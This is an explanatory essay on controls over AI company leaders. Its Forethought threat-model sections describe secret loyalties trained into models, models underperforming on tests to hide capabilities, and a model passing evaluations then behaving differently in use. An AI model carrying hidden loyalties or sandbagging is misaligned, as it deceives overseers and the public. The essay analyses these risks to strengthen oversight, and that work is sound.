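# Incentives for AI companies to adopt or resist internal controls on their leaders

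## Who could constrain an AI company's leaders, and by what means

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the world's most capable AI systems. Very few people run each one: a chief executive, often one or two other founders, and the senior scientists and engineers who direct training runs (the large computing jobs that turn data into a new model). These leaders decide what the company builds, who works on it, who gets access before the public, and when it is fit to sell.

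Other industries have long limited their leaders. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, auditors check the accounts, and prosecutors can bring charges. Why an AI company would accept or refuse limits on its own leaders is less settled. A control on leadership is a rule, body or technical measure that can stop, expose or remove a leader against that leader's will. Under this definition, a safety panel that a chief executive consults but may overrule is an advisory body rather than a control.

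Some leaders say they share the worry. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that after authoritarian governments "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". These companies own the data centres, train the models and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people. A month later Fortune (2026) quoted him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in a few companies. Such statements commit him to nothing, but outsiders can check what his company has promised to do about the problem.

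### Why leaders are a risk of their own

Any company with valuable secrets worries about insiders. An engineer who wanted to tamper with a model would have to get past colleagues, access rules and a security team, but a chief executive might only have to ask staff to do it.

Much of any misuse by a company's leaders would happen out of public view, because AI companies' staff use new models internally, sometimes for months, before customers see them. Some of these internal models are "helpful-only", meaning they have few safeguards. The research institute Forethought is concerned about both practices. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect companies to restrict access as models grow more dangerous. Those restrictions would bind ordinary staff, but a chief executive could insist on unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability.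 Restrictions meant to prevent widespread misuse would then leave a few people in control of the best models.

Leaders also have authority over the people who would have to catch their misconduct, since the head of security, the lawyers and the staff who read the logs all ultimately report to the chief executive. This makes management override possible, in which a senior person uses their rank to set aside a control that binds everyone else.

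*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides AI research into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next. AI has gone furthest in doing the work. By November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. AI is also taking over review. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. AI has taken over decisions least, and chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers in charge of safety policy still decide whether to approve a costly training run or a release.

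The companies report these numbers themselves, and each counts differently. Pistillo and colleagues also worry about AI agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, and they expect agents to take over the decisions as well as the labour before long. The period before that happens still matters for leaders, because the same few people at the top instruct a large amount of AI labour and few people see what it does.

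### The Forethought threat model

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from people who have scruples, as Davidson said in an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He mainly discussed heads of state, who must give their supporters a plausible justification for each step and cannot count on soldiers to break the law for them. AI systems that can replace the supporters and soldiers would remove that restraint. Forethought's report applies the same reasoning to the heads of AI companies and describes three routes.

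One concern is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Forethought gives a mundane example in which a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management refuses, saying these would hurt productivity. The company's AI staff will then do anything legal, including things that no law yet covers.

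A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition that someone trains into a model so that it serves one person's or group's interests while appearing to serve everyone. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Governments and armies could eventually buy models that had inherited the loyalty.

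The remaining route is exclusive access. If only a few executives can use systems that surpass human experts in cyberattack, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy, they may be able to outmanoeuvre everyone else, and they could hide this advantage by making the systems underperform on tests. Each route also makes the others easier. For example, exclusive access would leave outside auditors with weaker tools than the executives they were auditing.

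This argument is about future systems. Forethought states that all three routes depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, and grants that building a secret loyalty into a prominent model at that time would have taken so much technical work that somebody would probably have noticed. Since then, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, has reported that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs fail to detect them. It also cites a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such a habit could arise by accident and does not show a deliberate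 plan.

The argument depends on AI replacing the human helpers and on one company pulling far ahead of the rest. If several companies stay level, their models can check one another, and Forethought accepts that the risk is then much lower, though still serious. A sceptic could reasonably doubt both premises. The Apollo figures lend some support to the first, since they suggest that the need for human help is shrinking quickly, at least inside the companies.

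Forethought acknowledges that a leader bent on power could remove many of the protections along the way. It responds that some protections, such as the terms of a government contract, can't be changed without another party's consent, and that removing others would provoke people who can resist. It adds that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would never start without an easy opportunity. This seems right about a leader who drifts into temptation, but it is much less reassuring about one who plans ahead.

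### The available controls

The most drastic control is the power to dismiss the chief executive, which directors could use the same day they learned that he had lied to them about a model's test results. This works only if the directors do not owe him their seats, and some founders choose the directors themselves through supervoting shares, which give them a larger portion of the votes than of the company's value. A less drastic control is to give a particular decision to a committee of independent directors, who have no job at the company and no ties to its managers. Such a committee might have to approve every model release and hear from the safety staff without the chief executive present.

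Multi-party authorisation constrains leaders through the company's computer systems rather than its board, by requiring two or more people to approve a sensitive action. For example, a founder could not copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) until a colleague in another department agreed. Anthropic (2026) lists this control for access to weights among the non-binding security plans that it published in October 2024. If the founder can fire that colleague, however, the founder effectively controls both approvals.

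Companies already log much of what their staff do with models. To help constrain leaders, the logs must cover the leaders' own model use, and someone else must read them. That reader might be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-level access, who could discover, for example, that the chief executive had spent three nights asking an unrestricted model about the private affairs of two senators. Internal audit, which tests the company's own controls and reports to the board rather than to management, can check whether people follow the rules in practice. Its staff might take twenty requests for access to unreleased models, including the founders' requests, and count how many had the required approvals.

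A tester might check a model for secret loyalties by presenting it with the same accusation about its maker's chief executive and about a rival's, then comparing the answers. Simple tests like this can miss a well-hidden loyalty, so Forethought wants auditors to have access to the model's internals, the training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training to reveal later tampering.

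According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of retired safety targets, the company ran a related check in which it reviewed a representative sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, the public document that sets out how the model should behave. By October 2026 it had stopped doing so regularly, because the review had found nothing that existing processes were not already catching. Stopping was a sensible use of people's time if the danger is an honest mistake, but it is less reassuring if the danger is a leader. The people who run the existing processes also work for the leader, and a check for rare events will find nothing in most years anyway.

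Whistleblower protections can catch some abuses that formal controls miss. If a founder tells an engineer to add unexplained data to a training run, for example, she can report it to a director without losing her job. The model itself can also be a control. Forethought proposes that companies train models to refuse to help anyone get around security, insert a secret loyalty into a model or seize power. An agent ordered to write a hidden preference for the founder into its successor should then decline and alert others. This matters more as agents replace engineers who might have refused such orders. However, further training can remove the refusal, and technical staff routinely retrain models for research.

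### Controls on leaders and controls by leaders

Most of the safety measures that AI companies publish are controls that leaders impose on customers, staff and above all models, rather than on themselves. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Every policy that METR examined in its original study of August 2024 relied on capability thresholds, under which a company undertakes to add safeguards once a model can, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. Such thresholds limit what a company does with its models but do not affect who makes the company's decisions.

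Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) comes closest to naming the problem in print. It recommends that by the time AI could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of progress, developers should restrict the ability of insiders "up to and including the company's CEO" to bypass the rules on internal use. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. An appendix adds a limited commitment. If Anthropic builds such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will require itself to make a strong argument, along the lines of those recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would itself judge whether it was ahead. The restraint on the chief executive is therefore closest to a commitment when the company is far ahead, which is when Forethought would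 fear a leader most.

Anthropic's own commitments put weaker limits on its leaders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do in response. The board is told afterwards, as is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of the board. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models are already about as risky. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also let staff use a new model before its safety audit is complete, and Anthropic says the officer usually will. Anthropic's record of changes shows that in May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard for its most capable models at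 the time.

Other parts of the policy do apply to leaders, and nearly all of them could help expose a leader's misconduct, though very few could stop it. At least 200 employees see an unredacted version of each risk report, and the trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewer. Staff can report breaches anonymously and are promised protection from retaliation. If such a report concerns the scaling officer, at least one board member must receive it, but the clause does not mention the chief executive.

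Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal that by 1 January 2027 the company will keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". This would be among the strongest controls on leadership at any AI company if the founders count as insiders and someone outside their command reads the results. Otherwise, it would give the leaders a very powerful tool. The public version of the roadmap, from which Anthropic has removed sensitive details, does not specify whether either condition would be met.

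### What makes a pressure effective

Few leaders limit their own power unprompted, so much depends on the parties who might push them to do so, including investors, insurers, courts, customers, staff and governments. Some of these parties may want a safer AI company without wanting its leaders constrained. A corporate customer that fears a leak of its data, for example, wants strict rules for the company's engineers, but may be quite happy for a chief executive with unchecked power to enforce them.

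A party that wants to constrain an AI company's leaders also needs something to withhold, such as money, labour, insurance cover, business or a licence. The threat is only as strong as the loss the company would suffer if the party carried it out. A whole research team's threat to leave is stronger than one engineer's, because losing the team can delay a model.

It is harder than it seems for an outsider to tell whether a control works. Anyone can read that a company has a safety committee, but an outsider would need minutes, logs or an insider willing to talk to learn whether the committee has ever refused the chief executive anything, and what happened next.

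Finally, controls differ in how easily a leader can undo them. A chief executive can quickly rewrite an ordinary internal rule. Anthropic's scaling policy is harder to change because the board must approve changes in consultation with the trust, though the chief executive is one of the two people who propose them. A clause in a government contract is harder still to change, because the government has to agree. Forethought observes that laws are the hardest controls to establish and to remove.

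## Why insider-threat programmes rarely bind top executives

AI companies already employ people to stop insiders from stealing models or tampering with them, usually through an insider-threat programme. The programme limits what each employee can access, records what they do, flags and investigates odd behaviour, and punishes wrongdoers. A company could in principle use the same programme to constrain its leaders, but the people who run every step of it work for those leaders.

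### Where an executive escapes

Suppose an engineer wants to use a helpful-only model to plan a break-in at a rival company. Her manager must first request access for her, and the security team checks whether her job requires it. A chief executive who wants the same model can ask the head of security directly, and could arguably justify access to anything as part of his job. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on hidden tampering with AI models, point out that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls and can justify unusual access as a business need.

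The system logs an engineer's prompts once she has access, but a chief executive can ask for an exemption. He may have a good reason, since he might discuss a merger or a colleague's dismissal with the model, and a dozen security analysts should not read that. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, for instance on write-once drives. These would stop a leader from erasing entries, but they would not help if the system never logged his prompts.

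Insider-threat software compares each person's activity with what is normal for that person or for people in similar jobs. This works fairly well for engineers, because a company has hundreds of them, but it has only one chief executive, who may look at sales figures in the morning and test a biology model in the afternoon. An alert sensitive enough to catch the chief executive's misconduct would also go off constantly during legitimate work, and the analysts would soon mute it. If they left it on, a junior analyst would have to decide whether to report the head of her own chain of command.

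An investigator who suspects an engineer can take her laptop and interview her colleagues. This is harder when the suspect is the chief executive, because he runs the company that employs the investigator. The company's lawyers owe their duties to the company rather than to him, but they take instructions from him every day. He may well hear of the inquiry before it has found anything.

The last step is to impose a sanction. The engineer's manager can dismiss her, but only the board can dismiss the chief executive, and some founders can replace the board. Criminal law is also unclear. Banerjee and Aarne note that no one has tested whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers employees who corrupt a model through access they legitimately hold. It is hard to call a chief executive's access illegitimate when he has the authority to grant it.

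Executives are in one respect easier to catch than junior researchers. Banerjee and Aarne warn that junior researchers work directly with training data and model weights without attracting the attention an executive would. A chief executive who has not trained a model in years would need an engineer's help to tamper with one, and the engineer might refuse or tell someone. This protects the company as long as people rather than AI agents do that work.

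### When misuse is worth the risk

In the standard economic account of deterrence, someone tempted to misuse a model weighs the gain against the expected punishment, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the size of the sanction. If the expected punishment is larger, the misuse isn't worth it.

Suppose misconduct brings a gain of 2 units. A staff member has a 0.5 chance of getting caught and faces a sanction of 10, so her expected punishment is 5 and she has good reason to behave. An executive who runs the monitors might have a 0.1 chance of getting caught and face a sanction of 5, because the board would prefer a quiet resignation to a scandal. His expected punishment is 0.5, so misconduct leaves him 1.5 units better off on average.

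With these invented numbers, better monitoring of leaders does more good than harsher penalties. If the board doubled the executive's sanction to match the staff member's, his expected punishment would rise only to 1, which is still less than he stands to gain. If instead somebody independent ran the monitors and his chance of getting caught rose to 0.5, the expected punishment would be 2.5, just enough to deter him. If his chance of getting caught stayed at 0.1, the sanction would have to exceed 20 to deter him.

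Neither is enough when the prize is very large. If a leader could gain lasting control of the company, or of something bigger, the gain might be 50, far more than even the staff member's expected punishment of 5. A leader who succeeds may also escape punishment, since he would then control the people who might have punished him. The company therefore needs controls that make the attempt likely to fail, such as multi-party authorisation. If the leader would gain 50 and faces an expected punishment of 5, these controls would have to cut his chance of success below one in ten to deter him.

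The calculation also assumes that the leader recognises what he is doing as misuse. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard set by the US regulator of listed companies' auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, requires auditors to bear in mind that honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure, and that greater pressure makes the act easier to rationalise. A founder who believed that a rival's victory would be a disaster for the world could come to see building a secret loyalty into his company's model as a precaution. The threat of dismissal would probably do little to deter him.

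### What fraud investigators have found

The best available evidence comes from ordinary fraud, because nobody has comparable statistics on executives' misuse of AI models. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds that people commit against their own employers. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each member described the largest such case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The 2,402 usable answers differ sharply by the culprit's rank.

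| | Employees | Managers | Owners and executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 41% | 41% | 16% |
| Median loss | $50,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |
| Median time before detection | 8 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| Employer dismissed the culprit | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| No internal punishment | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Owners and executives commit fewer of these frauds, but theirs cost more than nine times as much as employees' frauds and go undetected almost three times as long. Both their chance of getting caught and their sanction are lower. Applying the ACFE's ratios to the example above gives a very crude estimate of the effect. If executives' chance of getting caught is 8/23 of the staff member's 0.5, and their sanction is 52/75 of her 10, their expected punishment is about 1.2. That is higher than 0.5, but still too low to deter someone with a gain of 2.

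These figures call for caution, partly because they include only cases that members investigated and chose to report. Executives who were never caught are missing, so the true gap in detection could be wider. On the other hand, executives handle more money, which would make their frauds larger even under perfect controls. Some of the culprits also own the business, and it is not obvious who would dismiss them.

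Investigators blamed an override of existing controls as the main weakness in about a fifth of frauds at every rank, from employees to owners, which is evidence against the simplest version of the argument. Frauds by owners and executives differed more in "poor tone at the top", which investigators blamed in 20% of them but in only 7% of all cases. Executives may seldom need to break a rule if everyone around them has learned not to mention it.

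Financial auditors nevertheless treat management override as a separate risk. The PCAOB's standard describes management as having a "unique ability to perpetrate fraud", because it can manipulate the accounts directly or through others. Auditors therefore have to test for override even at companies whose controls look sound. They examine individual accounting entries, check management's estimates for bias, and assess the business purpose of unusual transactions. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's equivalent, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

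AI auditing has no convention of assuming that management might override controls. An auditor who assumed this would want to check the chief executive's own use of models, every exemption from logging, and the purpose of any training run that lacked the usual approvals. Safety evaluators mostly examine the model itself.

### FTX and Volkswagen

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 shows that a small change can override a control. FTX let customers trade with borrowed money. To protect everyone else, its software automatically closed a customer's positions once their collateral no longer covered their losses. One customer was Alameda Research, a trading firm founded and mostly owned by FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified in 2023 that Bankman-Fried had him and another senior programmer change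 the code for Alameda. Its balance could fall below zero, its credit line reached $65 billion, and the software left its positions open when it would have closed any other customer's.

FTX customers were left about $8 billion short. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, a risk that had not deterred him.

The automatic liquidation worked on ordinary accounts, so an outsider who tested it on one would have been reassured. An older version of the PCAOB standard warned auditors about the overriding of controls that "otherwise appear to be operating effectively". Requiring a second person's approval would not have helped much either, because both programmers belonged to Bankman-Fried's inner circle. Such collusion is common. In the ACFE's survey, 49% of the frauds involved at least two people, and the median loss was $324,000 when three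 or more took part, against $55,000 for someone acting alone. A list of every account exempt from liquidation might have caught the problem, if someone who did not report to Bankman-Fried had compiled it directly from the database.

Banerjee and Aarne offer Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. Volkswagen's method is the closest to what could happen with AI. Software in its diesel cars used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to recognise an official emissions test. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions while driving them. A model with a secret loyalty could similarly pass its evaluations and then behave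 differently once in use.

In its 2017 plea agreement with American prosecutors, Volkswagen admitted that engineers had objected to the software in 2006, and that a manager had told them to continue and not to get caught. Their objection went up the chain of command to someone who wanted the software. Whether it reached the top is disputed, and Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive when the scandal broke, has denied knowing of the fraud. Volkswagen is therefore better evidence about senior managers than about chief executives. Neither case can show how often leaders do such things, since both are famous for going so badly wrong.

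### Insiders in the companies' safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly discuss people other than executives, or AI models. Anthropic's recommendation that the industry restrict even chief executives is an exception. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which the company explained that defending against "sophisticated insiders" would take security investments that it had not yet made. Delaney and colleagues are thinking mainly of employees who work with foreign intelligence services.

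OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that hold up against malicious actors "either internal or external". In theory, a chief executive could be such an internal actor. But the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are good enough, although the board can reverse it. In Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the passage on risky internal use addresses the threat that the model itself might undermine human control.

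Delaney and colleagues wrote their proposal in April 2026 to help companies meet new reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union. They want developers to report regularly on the risks of internal model use, including the risk from insiders, whom they define as "employees or contractors with privileged access". This definition can include chief executives, who are normally employees, but the evidence the proposal requests would rarely reveal anything about them.

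They sort that evidence into means, motive and opportunity. For motive, a company would describe its pre-hire background checks and count the people its security staff had flagged. Founders don't go through pre-hire checks, and few security teams would flag one. For opportunity, the company would report how many people can use models with reduced safeguards, and whether it logs and monitors their use. A company that gave 40 people such access and logged everyone's use except the chief executive's could disclose that exception or leave it out of its report.

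The proposal also recommends sending the section on insiders to regulators as a confidential annex, since a malicious insider could use it to get around the defences. This makes sense for engineers, but confidentiality would not keep the details from a chief executive, who would presumably have read the annex before it was sent. The proposal could cover leaders with fairly small additions, such as a separate count of executives with unrestricted access and the name of the person outside their command who reviews their logs.

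### Internal audit as a remedy

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues propose giving that sort of job to an internal audit unit that answers to the board. A chief audit executive would lead the unit and draw up a work plan for the directors to approve. Banks and listed companies have had such teams for decades. The auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to records, systems and staff.

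Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the models, of the surrounding systems (such as access controls and logs), and of governance, which includes release decisions and override controls. Governance audits are the cheapest and disrupt engineers the least, because auditors mostly interview people and read documents, but they are also the easiest audits to fool. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures on file in 2017 but still failed to fix known security holes before hackers used them. An audit of a chief executive that relied on interviews and minutes would have the same weakness, so the auditors would need the logs too.

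They would also need to get the data from its source rather than from the security team. An auditor could, for example, compare the computing hours a cloud provider billed with the hours in the company's records of training runs. An unexplained gap would suggest that somebody had run something without recording it, and the auditor could ask about it without accusing the chief executive of anything.

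Auditors normally review high-risk areas once a year, so a leader who knew the schedule could behave well in the relevant month. Gomez and colleagues also describe unscheduled reviews, which take six to eight weeks and might follow a release that went ahead without the required safety approvals. Continuous auditing, in which software tests the controls all the time, would be even harder to evade by behaving well temporarily. But the chief executive would again come close to controlling the monitoring if his engineers built and maintained that software.

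The harder problem is independence, which Gomez and colleagues, citing earlier work by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, acknowledge is difficult to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. For audit to constrain a chief executive, independent directors would need to decide the head of audit's hiring, pay and dismissal, and to meet the head of audit without the chief executive present. Those directors would also need the power to act on what they heard, because a report to a board that the founder chose and can replace might only warn the founder.

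Gomez and colleagues favour keeping the chief audit executive in-house and bringing in outside specialists for particular audits, for reasons of expertise, security and credibility. Outside specialists have a further advantage in audits of leaders, because they do not need the founder's goodwill to be promoted. They may still want the next contract, so their independence also depends on who awards it.

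### What a security team stands to gain

Somebody inside the company usually has to propose controls on its leaders. The security team knows best where the gaps are, but it has little to gain from pointing them out. Executives judge the team on how well it stops hackers, spies and leakers. If it proposes that a second person approve the founder's access to the weights, the founder, who sets its budget, may conclude that the team suspects him of theft. If the team says nothing and the founder later misuses a model, few people will blame security staff for failing to stop their own boss. Security staff can also tell themselves, with some justification, that each extra person who monitors the most sensitive work could leak it.

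Security teams' most promising argument for limiting a chief executive's access is that the limits guard against spies and blackmail. The chief executive's account is probably the most valuable one in the company to steal, and a spy who steals it can do whatever the chief executive can do. Limits on the account therefore protect the company from the spy. They also protect the chief executive from blackmail, since he cannot hand over what he cannot reach alone. A security team can make this argument without questioning the chief executive's character.

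This argument has limits, because a company can guard against stolen passwords without restricting its chief executive. It can require a physical security key or a phone call to confirm that the person logging in is the chief executive, and then let him do as he likes. Requiring a colleague to approve the action would stop both an impostor and the chief executive, but it is slower and more irritating, so a busy founder will tend to prefer the key. A security chief who wants the stronger rule will find it much easier to make the case if an insurer, a regulator or a large customer has already asked for it.

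## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

A chief executive can overrule his security team or ignore his auditors more easily than he can ignore a board with the power to dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. No other leading AI company's board has publicly tried to remove its chief executive against his will, so much of the argument about such controls refers to this case.

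### The directors and their reasons

On paper, the board had almost complete power. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money, but the charity's directors continued to govern both. Investors had no vote in choosing them. OpenAI (2023) noted in its announcement of the dismissal that most of the directors were independent and that the independent ones held no shares in the company. These directors could therefore remove the chief executive without risking their own wealth, and no shareholder could remove them for doing so.

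Three of the board's six members worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The dismissal required four votes, so without Altman's and Brockman's it needed those of Sutskever and all three independents.

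The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples.

More detail came out later, much of it under oath. Elon Musk, OpenAI's main early funder, sued Altman and the company for abandoning its charitable purpose, and his lawyers questioned Sutskever in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but saw no chance of success while most of the directors were friendly to Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote them a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make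 the directors' discussions "disappear".

In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about a colleague's opinion of the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviewed models before release. If the accusation was true, Altman came close to management override of a safety control. But Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

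Toner has given the fullest account by an independent director. In May 2024 she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned a start-up fund carrying OpenAI's name, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 she described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the pattern included "his resistance of board oversight". Altman blamed misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

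### Five days

The directors told almost nobody beforehand. Brockman later said that Murati was the only senior manager who knew, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article on AI start-ups (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. It kept him as president, but he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, initially responded calmly, saying that it remained committed to Murati and her team (quoted in O'Brien, 2023).

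By Saturday investors and staff were pressing the board to reverse its decision, and reporters heard that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back. That weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were much more open to it, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

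Sutskever also described a meeting in which OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission. A charity's directors could reasonably hold that view, since their duty was to the mission rather than to the company. Sutskever said he disagreed at the time, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

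On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was by then working for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research lab. That day staff sent the board an open letter threatening to resign and follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and then stepped down. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of 700 employees, or about 96%, signed that day. Later press counts rose above 700 out of roughly 770, a similar share.

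Sutskever signed too, three days after voting for the dismissal. At the trial he called this a "Hail Mary", and Observer quotes him as saying that otherwise "the company would be destroyed".

The staff could make this threat because Microsoft had agreed to take all of them. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, soon promised to match their pay. The offer also weakened the case for letting OpenAI collapse, because the same people would have built much the same models at Microsoft, where the charity's directors had no authority.

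Staff also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and press reports suggested that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt.

The two sides announced an agreement late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. The old board had won a little, since Altman spent almost four months without a seat and the new directors commissioned an outside review of the dismissal.

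### What the review and the trial added

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. After conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board the same month.

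The review therefore left the old board's legal power to act intact. The summary's account of Altman's conduct is harder to assess, because OpenAI has not published the full report, and Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the work, had joined the board in the deal that restored him. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

Murati, who had worked closely with Altman, testified at the trial that he told people contradictory things and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her account and Sutskever's support each other less than they seem to, because most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her. Sutskever never checked her stories with the other people involved. Asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him, and that he had since learned to treat second-hand knowledge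 as a reason to investigate further.

Sutskever's financial position makes his criticism somewhat more credible. He still held a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both facts gave him reason to soften his criticism of Altman.

The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his board.

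Sutskever called the dismissal process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. This is only part of the explanation, since he had been gathering evidence for about a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The directors also had a reason to keep the plan secret. If they had consulted staff and investors first, Altman would probably have found out and might have kept his job by adding friendly directors or persuading one of the four to change sides. But because they kept the plan from him, nobody outside the boardroom was ready to defend the decision. Sutskever told the lawyers that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

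An internal audit unit like the one Gomez and colleagues propose might have eased this dilemma. If its staff had routinely checked whether Altman's statements to the board were true, the directors would have had evidence from several sources, and Altman would have had less reason to treat each question as the start of a plot against him.

### Why nearly everyone signed

Staff may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, to protect the value of their shares, under pressure from colleagues, or because the board had not explained itself. Many may have wanted to save the company, as Sutskever did. The letter therefore doesn't prove that an AI company's staff will reject every check on their leader.

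Nearly everyone would sign under most of these explanations, so the number of signatures is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. Suppose an outsider thinks loyalty and money are equally likely to be an employee's main motive. He expects 95% of the loyal employees to sign, and 90% of those protecting their shares. If he then learns that a particular employee signed, by Bayes' rule he should raise his estimate of the chance that she acted out of loyalty from 50% to only 51%. The other signatures add little, because people signed within hours of one another and knew that their colleagues were signing. No one has a theory of motives precise enough to predict that 96% of employees would sign rather than 90%.

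Staff asked for two new lead independent directors, naming Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd, and complained mainly that the existing directors were incompetent. They did not demand an end to the charity's control, and they then went back to work under a board that was having Altman investigated and on which he had no seat. This is fairly good evidence against the claim that they opposed any check on him, although staff who wanted a weaker check might also have asked for new directors. The signatories did reject the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe.

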